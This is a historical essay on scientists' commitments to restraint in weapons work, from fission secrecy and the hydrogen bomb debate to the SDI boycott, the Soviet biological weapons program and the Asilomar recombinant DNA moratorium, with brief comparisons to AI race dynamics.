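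In June the Physical Review nevertheless printed a paper from Berkeley on the first step towards plutonium, because its two authors had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. At about the same time Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a new member of the National Academy of Sciences, got one of its committees to take up the question of publication. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would pass the sensitive ones to a few researchers and publish them later with their original dates. The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit had imposed complete censorship on American fission research. As France was falling, Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially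 on a war basis".

Breit asked physicists for much the same sacrifice as Weisskopf had. But Breit could act through a recognised American institution, and a handful of editors could enforce the rule without relying on every laboratory to keep its word. The danger was also far more obvious by then. Because these changes all came within about a year, we can't say how much each contributed.

Secrecy is also an unusual commitment because fear of a rival state makes it easier to keep. The closer the rival seems, the more reason physicists have to avoid teaching it how to build the weapon. Szilard, the most determined advocate of secrecy, was also among the first to urge the American government to support work on fission.

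### The missing German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, joined the atomic bomb project because he thought an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Early in 1944 he moved to the Los Alamos weapons laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. By the end of that year, his reason for working on the bomb no longer applied.

The evidence came from Alsos, an American intelligence mission sent to find out how far German physicists had got. In late 1944 its members entered Strasbourg and found signs that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, presumably passed this on to James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists at Los Alamos. Chadwick told Rotblat, who then asked to leave the project.

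*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay Rotblat wrote forty years later, describes what followed. Los Alamos's intelligence chief produced a thick dossier that made him out to be a Soviet spy. Rotblat could refute the main allegations because the agents had attached dates to conversations that never took place. The chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

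Historians have complicated this story. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reported a talk by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, who argued that Rotblat's superiors pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. In December 1944 Groves and the British were quarrelling over French scientists on the project who wanted to return to liberated Paris and see Joliot, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from the British team. Brown also said that Rotblat kept teaching nuclear physics for some years to people he knew would work on the British bomb. In his original essay, Rotblat had warned that he was leaving out personal matters that were not unimportant.

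Rotblat wrote that he had a "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Groves's biographer, Stan Norris, commented under Wellerstein's post that the dinner probably took place at the end of the month, which means that Rotblat stayed for about eight more months. Another commenter quoted a 1998 interview in which Rotblat explained why he stayed. He had seen on arrival how enormous an effort the bomb required and had realised that Germany was unlikely to manage it, but he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". The news about the German project seems to have influenced his departure more than Groves's remark did. Brown's account is compatible with that, since Rotblat may have wanted to leave just when Chadwick wanted him gone.

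The fear that Germany had a shortcut to the bomb was hard to dispel, because evidence that it was short of money, factories or time could not rule one out. Rotblat stopped believing in a shortcut only after investigators had looked at what the Germans were doing. Norris thinks that Groves tried to restrict news of the findings so that the scientists would keep working, although Samuel Goudsmit, the investigators' scientific leader, probably told some of them. According to The New York Review of Books, security officials threatened Rotblat with arrest if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. The people who most wanted the bomb finished could therefore influence how close the physicists thought Germany was to having one.

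Nearly everyone at Los Alamos stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The whole laboratory knew of the surrender, so ignorance can't explain why they stayed. Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to leave on grounds of conscience. According to an account in the CERN Courier, it was also common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to make an atomic bomb. In the racing model described earlier, a leader who learns that the runner-up is far behind can be careful, but the Los Alamos staff hurried to assemble the bombs.

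Rotblat asked colleagues why they kept working on the bomb, first before he announced that he was leaving and again many years later. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all of these scientists had a social conscience, and that most of the rest were content to let somebody else decide how their work was used. He was not a neutral judge of the people who stayed. But Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was almost as blunt at a security hearing in 1954. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) quotes his testimony that only when the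 bomb fell on Japan "did we start thinking about the moral implications".

Fear of Germany had brought these people to the project, but by 1945 they had several other reasons to finish it, none of which depended on a rival having a bomb. Few had said in advance that they would stop if Germany proved to be far behind. Even Rotblat had made no public promise to do so. His departure was a personal refusal, which he first explained publicly in a 1985 essay. He ended the essay by admitting that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

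### Objections from Chicago in 1945

Physicists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago protested more openly, but mostly about how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee of seven, including Szilard, warned against an unannounced attack on Japan in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They wanted the United States to reveal the weapon by demonstrating it in an uninhabited place, which they thought would make an international agreement on nuclear weapons easier to reach. The Nuclear Museum quotes their argument that America would be at a disadvantage in a nuclear war because so much of its population and industry was in a few cities.

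Franck and his colleagues also argued for waiting because of the prospect of an arms race, which people usually cite as a reason to hurry. Their argument would appeal to someone who cared only about winning. They expected the first demonstration to give a "flying start" to an unlimited arms race unless an international agreement followed at once. If that race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay it for as long as possible to increase its lead (passage reproduced in Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

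Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but an aide falsely told him that the Secretary of War was out of town. A panel of scientists advising the government, including Fermi and Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, then rejected a demonstration. The panel concluded that no technical test would persuade Japan to surrender, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history.

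On 17 July, the day after the first bomb test, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). Szilard wrote that the scientists had until recently feared an atomic attack on America, but that with Germany's defeat "this danger is averted". He argued that America's lead now brought an "obligation of restraint". He used a large perceived lead as a reason for limits, much as Anthropic does in its promise to delay while it is well ahead. Szilard asked only that President Truman not use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after hearing the detailed terms, and that even then he weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. He did not ask anyone to stop building bombs, and Truman appears not to have seen the petition before the attack on Hiroshima.

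Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", in many cases with the date their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, concluded that officials probably drew up the lists to retaliate against the signers.

The laboratory also polled its staff that month. Its director, Farrington Daniels, had section chiefs show scientists five possible procedures, and each scientist submitted the number of their choice in an envelope. Daniels reported 150 votes in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945).

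| Procedure | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
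| Keep the work as secret as possible and do not use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Gizmodo noted that both supporters and opponents of the bombing could cite the poll. Daniels estimated that about two thirds of the academic staff he polled had voted. About 83 percent chose some kind of demonstration, but 87 percent chose a procedure that allowed full military use in the end. The most popular choice, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the most ambiguous. It might mean bombing a remote military target or, on a strained reading, a city with a base in it. Only 13 percent rejected military use in that war, although Germany, the enemy they had raced against, had surrendered more than two months earlier. The poll did not include an option to stop the work.

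### A real rival: the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, the US Atomic Energy Commission reviewed its whole program and paid particular attention to a hydrogen bomb, which physicists called the Super. A fission bomb would set off fusion in deuterium, and because deuterium is cheap, designers could keep adding more to make a bigger explosion. The commission's memorandum to the president, in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, described a weapon that could obliterate 100 square miles or more. Teller had wanted to build one for years. In 1945 he had made an early form of the argument that others would build it anyway, telling Fermi that if such a weapon was possible, American scientists could at most delay it by some years.

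The commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met on 29 and 30 October 1949, with Oppenheimer as chair. The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave an energetic program a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight still opposed an all-out effort and hoped the world could avoid the weapon.

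Six members wanted America to make an "unqualified commitment" not to develop the Super, which this report calls a unilateral commitment. The other two wanted a competitor-contingent commitment, which would depend on how the Soviet government responded to a proposal to renounce the weapon.

Oppenheimer and the rest of the majority wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They thought it could become a weapon of genocide, since its power had no natural limit and using it would mean killing civilians in vast numbers. They argued that an American super bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that if the Russians ever used one, America could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a super bomb. They also hoped to set an example by not building it.

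Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language in their separate statement, calling the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". But they wanted the president to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because instruments would very probably detect another country's test. The full committee had already explained that nobody could be sure a design would work without exploding it. A country could therefore design a weapon in secret, but would very probably be detected when it tested one. The United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test from a distance, and the test moratorium of 1958–61 would also depend on monitoring from outside.

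The committee could recommend this restraint partly because it was asking for more weapons of other kinds. In the same report it called for a larger supply of material for fission bombs and more work on battlefield atomic weapons. Without the hydrogen bomb, the country would still have fission bombs, a powerful substitute that both statements relied on for retaliation.

The commitment was also less absolute than its wording. At Oppenheimer's 1954 security clearance hearing, a lawyer read the word "never" back to him. Oppenheimer agreed that the majority had opposed the program itself, not just a crash version of it. But in an exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said they had told the commission that their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". He had good reason to sound flexible in 1954, so his testimony is weak evidence of what he meant in 1949. Fermi testified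 that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born", because it might be easier to ban something that did not yet exist. If that failed, he thought America should go ahead, with considerable regret.

Truman never proposed the pledge to Moscow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had advised that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. On 31 January 1950 Truman met the three officials he had asked to study the question. According to a State Department aide's later account, he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when the officials said yes, he said America had no choice. He announced the same day that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He had asked what the Soviet Union could do in principle, and nobody in the room knew how far it had actually got.

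### Hans Bethe's change of mind

Bethe is a useful case because he refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and then helped to build it, and we can date the steps. In October 1949 Teller asked him to work on it full time at Los Alamos. Bethe was torn, but he declined after talking for hours with Weisskopf, who persuaded him that even winning a war with such weapons would leave a world not worth having.

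The Soviet atomic test had already taken place by then, and Bethe still opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman decided three months later to pursue it. In February 1950 he wrote to the director of Los Alamos that he could not in good conscience work on the weapon, though he would reconsider if there was a war. That spring he argued against it in Scientific American.

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The war led Bethe to begin some work on fusion that summer, which is consistent with the exception he had made in February, but it did not convince him that the United States should have a hydrogen bomb. He testified in 1954 that he had mainly hoped to prove the bomb impossible, because nothing would have made the country safer than such a proof.

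For a while he had grounds for that hope, because calculations in 1950 suggested that Teller's original design would not work. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different design, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate store of fusion fuel before igniting it. Most physicists who studied it were soon convinced it would work. Bethe concluded that Soviet physicists could find the same idea, and he spent months at Los Alamos in 1952 helping to turn it into a bomb. The first test, on 1 November 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

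The Korean War ended Bethe's refusal to do any work on fusion, and the Teller–Ulam design turned that work into an effort to build a hydrogen bomb. He learned nothing from either event about Soviet progress on the weapon. The design was new evidence about physics, and he concluded from it that if the weapon was possible for Americans, it was possible for Russians too.

Oppenheimer's resistance faded at about the same time. He told the hearing that the 1949 program had made so little technical sense that people could argue against wanting the weapon even if they could have it. He said the 1951 program was "technically so sweet" that they could no longer argue this. Both men had kept up a moral objection while the weapon looked unlikely to work. Bethe later told an interviewer that he had also worked on the bomb because someone else would have built it without him, and because he might still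 do some good for disarmament from inside Los Alamos. He thought this reasoning had been logical, but sometimes wished he had been a more consistent idealist.

### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Andrei Sakharov, one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a famous dissident, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. He had joined the Soviet work in 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin and the officials around him would have seen an American halt as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have kept going in both cases, to avoid the trap or to exploit the mistake.

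His view carries weight because he knew the Soviet program from the inside and had no wish to flatter either government. But he was a young physicist in 1950 and took no part in Stalin's decisions. He was also judging how Stalin would have responded to a halt that America never proposed. The Soviet program's early start supports him on one point, since American work on the Super after 1949 can't have caused a program that already existed. It is weaker evidence on whether Stalin would have agreed to stop before a test if he knew that America could detect one.

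Even if Sakharov was right, America might have lost little by waiting. Herbert York, who had directed a weapons laboratory that worked on hydrogen bombs, reviewed the decision in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* after the government released the committee's report. According to the article's opening, the committee was basically correct. In November 1952 the United States tested a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, slightly more than the yield of the first Soviet thermonuclear device, tested in August 1953. The Soviets did not test a bomb comparable to the Teller–Ulam design until November 1955.

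The committee's majority had said it was by no means certain that the Russians would succeed within a decade. They succeeded in six years, so the majority was too hopeful in suggesting a long delay, but its claim about retaliation held up better. Sakharov and York can both be right, because Sakharov's argument is about what the Soviet Union would have done and York's is about how much that would have endangered the United States. A government that cared mainly about deterring an attack could have waited for a Soviet test and responded then, but one that wanted to avoid even a few years of Soviet superiority would still have gone ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

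The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed would have shown whether Stalin was willing to stop, though the United States would have lost some time if he was not. In 1952 a panel of State Department consultants chaired by Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test to keep an agreement possible. The government went ahead with the test.

### Refusing missile-defence money

Thousands of physicists made a more explicit promise in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), nicknamed Star Wars, soon offered money to university scientists. In 1985 Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, young physicists at Cornell, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois started petitions against SDI, which they later merged.

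Thomsen (2018), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, reproduces the pledge in full. The signers called SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous". They argued that no system could defend the whole population against a Soviet attack, and that a weaker one would encourage both sides to build more weapons. They also feared that secrecy would spread into university research and that famous universities would lend the program credibility just by taking its money. The pledge was short and in principle easy to check, since the signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The program depended "crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", according to an early Cornell version printed in Physics Today.

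By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. By October the organisers counted nearly 7,000 people and almost 60 percent of the combined faculty in twenty leading departments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'*. These signature counts don't show how many people later turned down money they could have had.

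The boycott's effect on the program is hard to detect. Kogut hoped to slow SDI's growth long enough for Congress to reconsider and cancel it. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan asked for, but it had many other reasons to, including the cost. Meanwhile, the share of physics research that SDI or the Pentagon paid for kept growing. An SDI official pointed out that very little of the program was basic research, so it did not depend much on the people who had signed. Engineers were also more interested in SDI than physicists were. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts, according to Physics Today. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* profiles a Cornell engineer who used SDI money to grow semiconductor crystals and did not think of his work as missile defence.

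Cornell's administration acted on part of the complaint. It required researchers applying for SDI money to state that the university did not allow classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity.

Scientists who refused Star Wars money gave up less than Rotblat or Bethe had, but they still risked losing funding. In The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* (1985), Elliott Lieb, a Princeton professor, expected turning down the money would probably hurt individual researchers, and a younger colleague said other funding was getting tight. Still, 42 of the 56 faculty and senior researchers in their department signed. A Pentagon official had told the Senate that he was not keen to give research money to people who openly rejected the Pentagon's aims. But most of the signers worked at universities, could apply for other grants and kept their jobs.

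They also had little reason to fear a Soviet lead in a system that many physicists doubted would work. In a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen physicists for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed SDI, two thirds thought it improbable that the program could defend the whole population. They also thought, by 83 percent to 11 percent, that the Russians could find countermeasures even to a system that worked against existing weapons. Sheldon Glashow of Harvard told Physics Today that his colleagues felt the idea of a perfect shield was more an insult to their scientific judgment than to their morals. Bethe stopped refusing to work on the hydrogen bomb when he came to believe that it would work, but the SDI signers did not have to decide whether to keep refusing to work on a system they believed would succeed.

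Even this less demanding pledge was too much for scientists whose employers depended on the money. In 1986, opponents of SDI at government and industrial laboratories instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit the program to exploratory research. They did not ask for a boycott because staff there had little control over where their funding came from, and a pledge might have amounted to a promise to resign. More than 2,000 people had signed the letter by October.

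## Biological weapons: a ban without inspection

In 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union still had them. In 1972 both countries signed a treaty banning them, though neither could check whether the other was complying. By then the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its program into the largest any country has had. The KGB, its security service, told the program's scientists that the Americans were cheating.

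### Nixon's renunciation

By the late 1960s American scientists were studying 22 microorganisms as possible weapons, according to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the memoir of Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who moved to the United States in 1992. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological warfare, ordered the stockpile destroyed and limited research to defensive work such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended the renunciation to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, but he kept chemical weapons.

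Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons. He told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with them. His advisers also thought germs impractical in war, although secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a mass scale, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The article suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that such weapons were not worth the effort. It also mentions criticism of his government for using toxic herbicides in Vietnam.

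The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had made a related argument in September 1969, in a memorandum to his friend Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. According to The New York Review of Books, Meselson warned that an American program would pioneer a technology that would leak out and that other states could copy. He thought that America was helping its rivals build these weapons, whereas people who say that a rival will build a weapon anyway assume that it doesn't need their help.

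The Soviet program supports him. In a statement to a congressional committee, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Milton Leitenberg (2014) said that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American program before 1969. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, notes that one Soviet bomblet closely resembled an American design that the United States had declassified.

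The American renunciation held partly because Nixon's government made it hard to undo. It destroyed the stockpile in 1971 and 1972 and gave most of the buildings at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the center of the program, to the National Cancer Institute. About 2,200 researchers and technicians lost their jobs. No part of the armed forces relied on germs as the air force relied on bombers, so few powerful people wanted the program back. The United States also had a substitute, as it did when advisers opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Giving up a working weapon while facing a hostile rival was a real test of a commitment, though not a severe one.

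### The treaty and the Soviet expansion

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may still grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so whether it is violating the treaty can depend on how it intends to use the anthrax.

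The convention provides for no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Britain had proposed the treaty, and its draft banned research, but the final text dropped that ban. Leitenberg says the final text also dropped on-site verification, though other historians deny that the British draft ever included it.

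At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's germ-weapons program. The Soviet Union had therefore already decided to break the convention when it signed.

Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation set up in about 1973 that looked like a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise but answered to a military directorate. The cover was plausible because the Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry growing microbes for medicines and food supplements. One plant at Omutninsk, where Alibek trained, did make pesticides, as it officially claimed, and many of its workers knew nothing about its other purpose.

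Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the whole Soviet program, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a similar number. Seven or eight reserve plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems, although its stockpile still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. Alibek and Handelman put the workforce in the late 1980s at more than 60,000, about half of them at Biopreparat, and spending in 1990 at close to a billion dollars.

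Alibek was first deputy chief of Biopreparat from 1988, so he was in a position to know such figures, but he is not right about everything. He writes that by the 1970s Soviet engineers could deliver germs by intercontinental missile, but Leitenberg found no evidence that they ever had a warhead that could do this.

### What the scientists heard

Alibek arrived at Omutninsk in 1975 as a young army doctor. A KGB officer told him that the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a treaty against biological weapons, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". Alibek sincerely answered that he believed it too. He recalls the five-minute interview as the only time in his career that an official raised a question of ethics.

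This was standard practice. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that all the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended KGB briefings about a secret American program that the Soviet Union had to match. Some had found the briefings slanted and crudely patriotic. The two researchers interviewed only about a dozen such scientists, all after the event, when having believed in an American program was a convenient excuse.

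The belief was reasonable given what they could see. Alibek and Handelman describe colleagues who noticed that a small army medical unit had stayed at Fort Detrick, supposedly for defensive research, and that it grew every year. The colleagues also read American press reports and congressional hearings in which Americans voiced the same suspicion. Some of that suspicion was justified, because in 1975 a Senate committee established that CIA officials had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. The amount was tiny next to a weapons program, but a Soviet reader could fairly wonder what else the Americans had kept.

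Nixon's visible acts did little to reassure Moscow. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a delegation around former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The usual Soviet theory, as Zilinskas reconstructs it, was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies. A tour of Fort Detrick could not have refuted this theory, and Soviet officials knew such a scheme was possible because the Soviet Union was doing something similar with Biopreparat.

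Some scientists who believed in an American program still had moral doubts about their own work. Vladimir Rumyantsev, who had trained with Alibek, would lie on his bed drinking vodka, and once asked him how doctors could do this. About four months into his training, Alibek himself travelled five hours by train to post a letter where he hoped the KGB would not open it. In it he asked his father, a decorated veteran, to write to the defence minister and get him reassigned. The attempt failed, and Alibek stayed for 17 years. By his own account, he stayed because he enjoyed the work and was good at it, not because of the American threat.

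According to Powell's *Return to Obolensk*, Igor Domaradskij, a plague specialist at Biopreparat, later insisted that he and the virologist Viktor Zhdanov had thought of themselves as making "strains, not weapons". Domaradskij studied the genetics of the plague germ and left it to others to dry it, turn it into a spray and prepare it for missiles. Zhdanov had been the first to propose that the world eradicate smallpox. A scientist who thinks this way doesn't need to believe in a foreign threat, because he doesn't think he is crossing a line.

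### The American deception

Some of what Moscow heard about a secret American program came from the American government. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research, hoping to mislead Soviet scientists. After Nixon renounced biological weapons, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive germ program. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year, according to Leitenberg, who calls the scheme "incomprehensibly foolish". Garthoff (2000) had earlier asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

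Experts disagree about how much harm the deception did, and Leitenberg has taken both sides. His 2012 book with Zilinskas suggests that the false stories may have led to the massive growth of the Soviet anthrax program, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, he told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

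The timing means the messages could have had some influence. They ran from late 1969 to mid-1971, and the Soviet leadership decided on the expansion sometime between 1969 and the end of 1971. Leitenberg bases his later view partly on Central Committee papers that never mention the American claims. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, when officials had little reason to discuss a spy's reports from 15 years earlier. He also relies on interviews with former officials and senior scientists. By 1990, Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who had approved the expansion, and the two men who had done most to promote it were dead.

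There is better evidence that the deception was not the main cause. The Soviet program began in 1928, when no other country had one, so fear of America can't explain why it existed. In August 1967 a secret Soviet decree reviewed the evidence of a large American program, which was sound then, and called for preparations to match it. The double agent was therefore telling Moscow that the American program, which it had correctly believed in for years, still existed. The deception probably made that belief harder for the Soviet leaders to give up, just when Nixon had given them a reason to drop it.

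### Who wanted the program

According to Domaradskij, the Soviet biological weapons program was producing so little in the late 1960s that the military command considered ending it. Many generals thought nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's renunciation may have strengthened their case, since the Americans appeared to have reached the same conclusion. The American example may therefore have had some effect in Moscow before other people overcame it.

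The most important of them was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and politically skilled biochemist who advised the Politburo, the country's top decision-making body. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because the state had for decades backed the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressed genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, especially in genetic engineering, the transfer of genes between organisms. In 1970 or 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed the new methods for biological weapons. He could argue that the Pentagon was bound to use genetic engineering to make deadlier germs.

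Colleagues remembered Ovchinnikov saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas doesn't vouch for the quotation, but several scientists told him that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons and wanted influence and research funds. This is race framing used to raise money, much like Sam Altman's later warning to American officials about a Chinese AGI project. It worked for Ovchinnikov, and the state got a weapons program along with the biological research.

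His ally in the armed forces was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the germ-weapons program for years and wanted to save it. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to help generals win funding, and hardly anyone had a high enough clearance to contradict it. Soviet analysts also misread what Americans published. They probably took a 1970 article in an American army journal, on weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups, as a sign of official policy, because a similar article in the Soviet Union would have been one.

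The Soviet General Staff wanted the weapons because it considered its nuclear forces weaker than America's, and germs might kill many of the Americans who survived a nuclear war. Many of the scientists thought the real target was China, which had fought border clashes with Soviet troops in 1969. If so, whether America had its own program would have mattered little. Zilinskas also writes that the work went ahead partly because it could probably be kept secret. The treaty had no inspections, which made secrecy easier.

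The scientists had simpler reasons to stay. Alibek earned as much as a government minister and was Biopreparat's youngest-ever first deputy director. Recruits signed a pledge of secrecy and the KGB watched them, so they could not have circulated a petition as American physicists did against missile defence. We can't tell how many would have refused if they had been free to, or if they had known that the American program was over. The evidence does indicate that the leaders had other reasons to expand the program, and that the story of American cheating mainly helped to persuade doubtful generals and reassure recruits.

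### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Meanwhile, Western biologists were setting limits on the same technology. The Soviet biologist Aleksandr Baev credited Paul Berg, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, all Americans, with opening the era of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 those three and eight colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses into bacteria. The signatories feared that such bacteria might escape and spread disease.

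The pause lasted about seven months, and nobody is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists and some from the Soviet Union, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the researchers it funded.

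The pause was easy to keep. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and the people asking for restraint included the leaders of the field, so a scientist who stopped wasn't giving the lead to a less scrupulous competitor. The limit was narrow, and everyone expected it to end soon. Scientists also knew that a careless accident might bring much harsher laws. Anyone who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results, and publication was the main reward for the work.

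The rules came under more strain once researchers were competing for a valuable result. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing Harvard to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified as safe. But the teams were competing only for scientific credit and commercial advantage, and losing would not have endangered anyone's country.

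The organisers of Asilomar had kept biological warfare off the agenda. The Americans who paused their research did not know that Soviet laboratories were starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons, so they never had to decide whether to keep their moratorium despite a military rival. Two months after the meeting, a Biopreparat recruiter visited Alibek's medical school in Siberia and told him the job had something to do with biological defence.

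### How the Soviet program came to light

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a leak from a weapons plant but had no right to inspect it, and some experts, including Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed that the victims had been living and working downwind of the plant.

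In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and exposed the program by describing the work there. Until then Western intelligence on the program had been poor, although it employed tens of thousands of people. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close the program. Leitenberg found from Politburo documents that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the program and repeatedly denied that it existed.

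The two sides also agreed to visit each other's laboratories. Alibek, who had directed the Soviet program's concealment since 1988, reluctantly hosted British and American experts at Soviet sites in January 1991. In December he went with a Soviet team to four American sites. The team demanded to see a suspicious round building at Fort Detrick and found road salt inside. At the former weapons plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, Alibek noticed dust on the floors and an abandoned notebook from 1973. Fort Detrick had two anthrax specialists, compared with two thousand in the Soviet program. Before the tour ended, he was convinced that the Americans had stopped their weapons program.

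Some of the military officers on the tour saw the same things and thought the Americans were hiding the evidence well. Biopreparat's director, Yuri Kalinin, had told the team before it left to bring back proof of an American program. The team's report contained no proof, but Kalinin attached a summary claiming that the team had found some, and the military recommended that Russia's offensive research continue. Alibek says this finally led him to resign early in 1992, though he had other reasons by then, including the collapse of the Soviet Union. If fear of an American program had sustained the Soviet one, the report should have weakened the case for continuing, but Kalinin falsified it instead. Alibek came to think that senior officials had known all along that there was no serious American program, and that they had used the story to instil "a sense of urgency" in people like him.

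President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed. In September of that year, Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological laboratories. Talks on arranging this access failed in 1996, and the three main laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. Russian officials have since gone back to saying that the Soviet Union did only defensive research.

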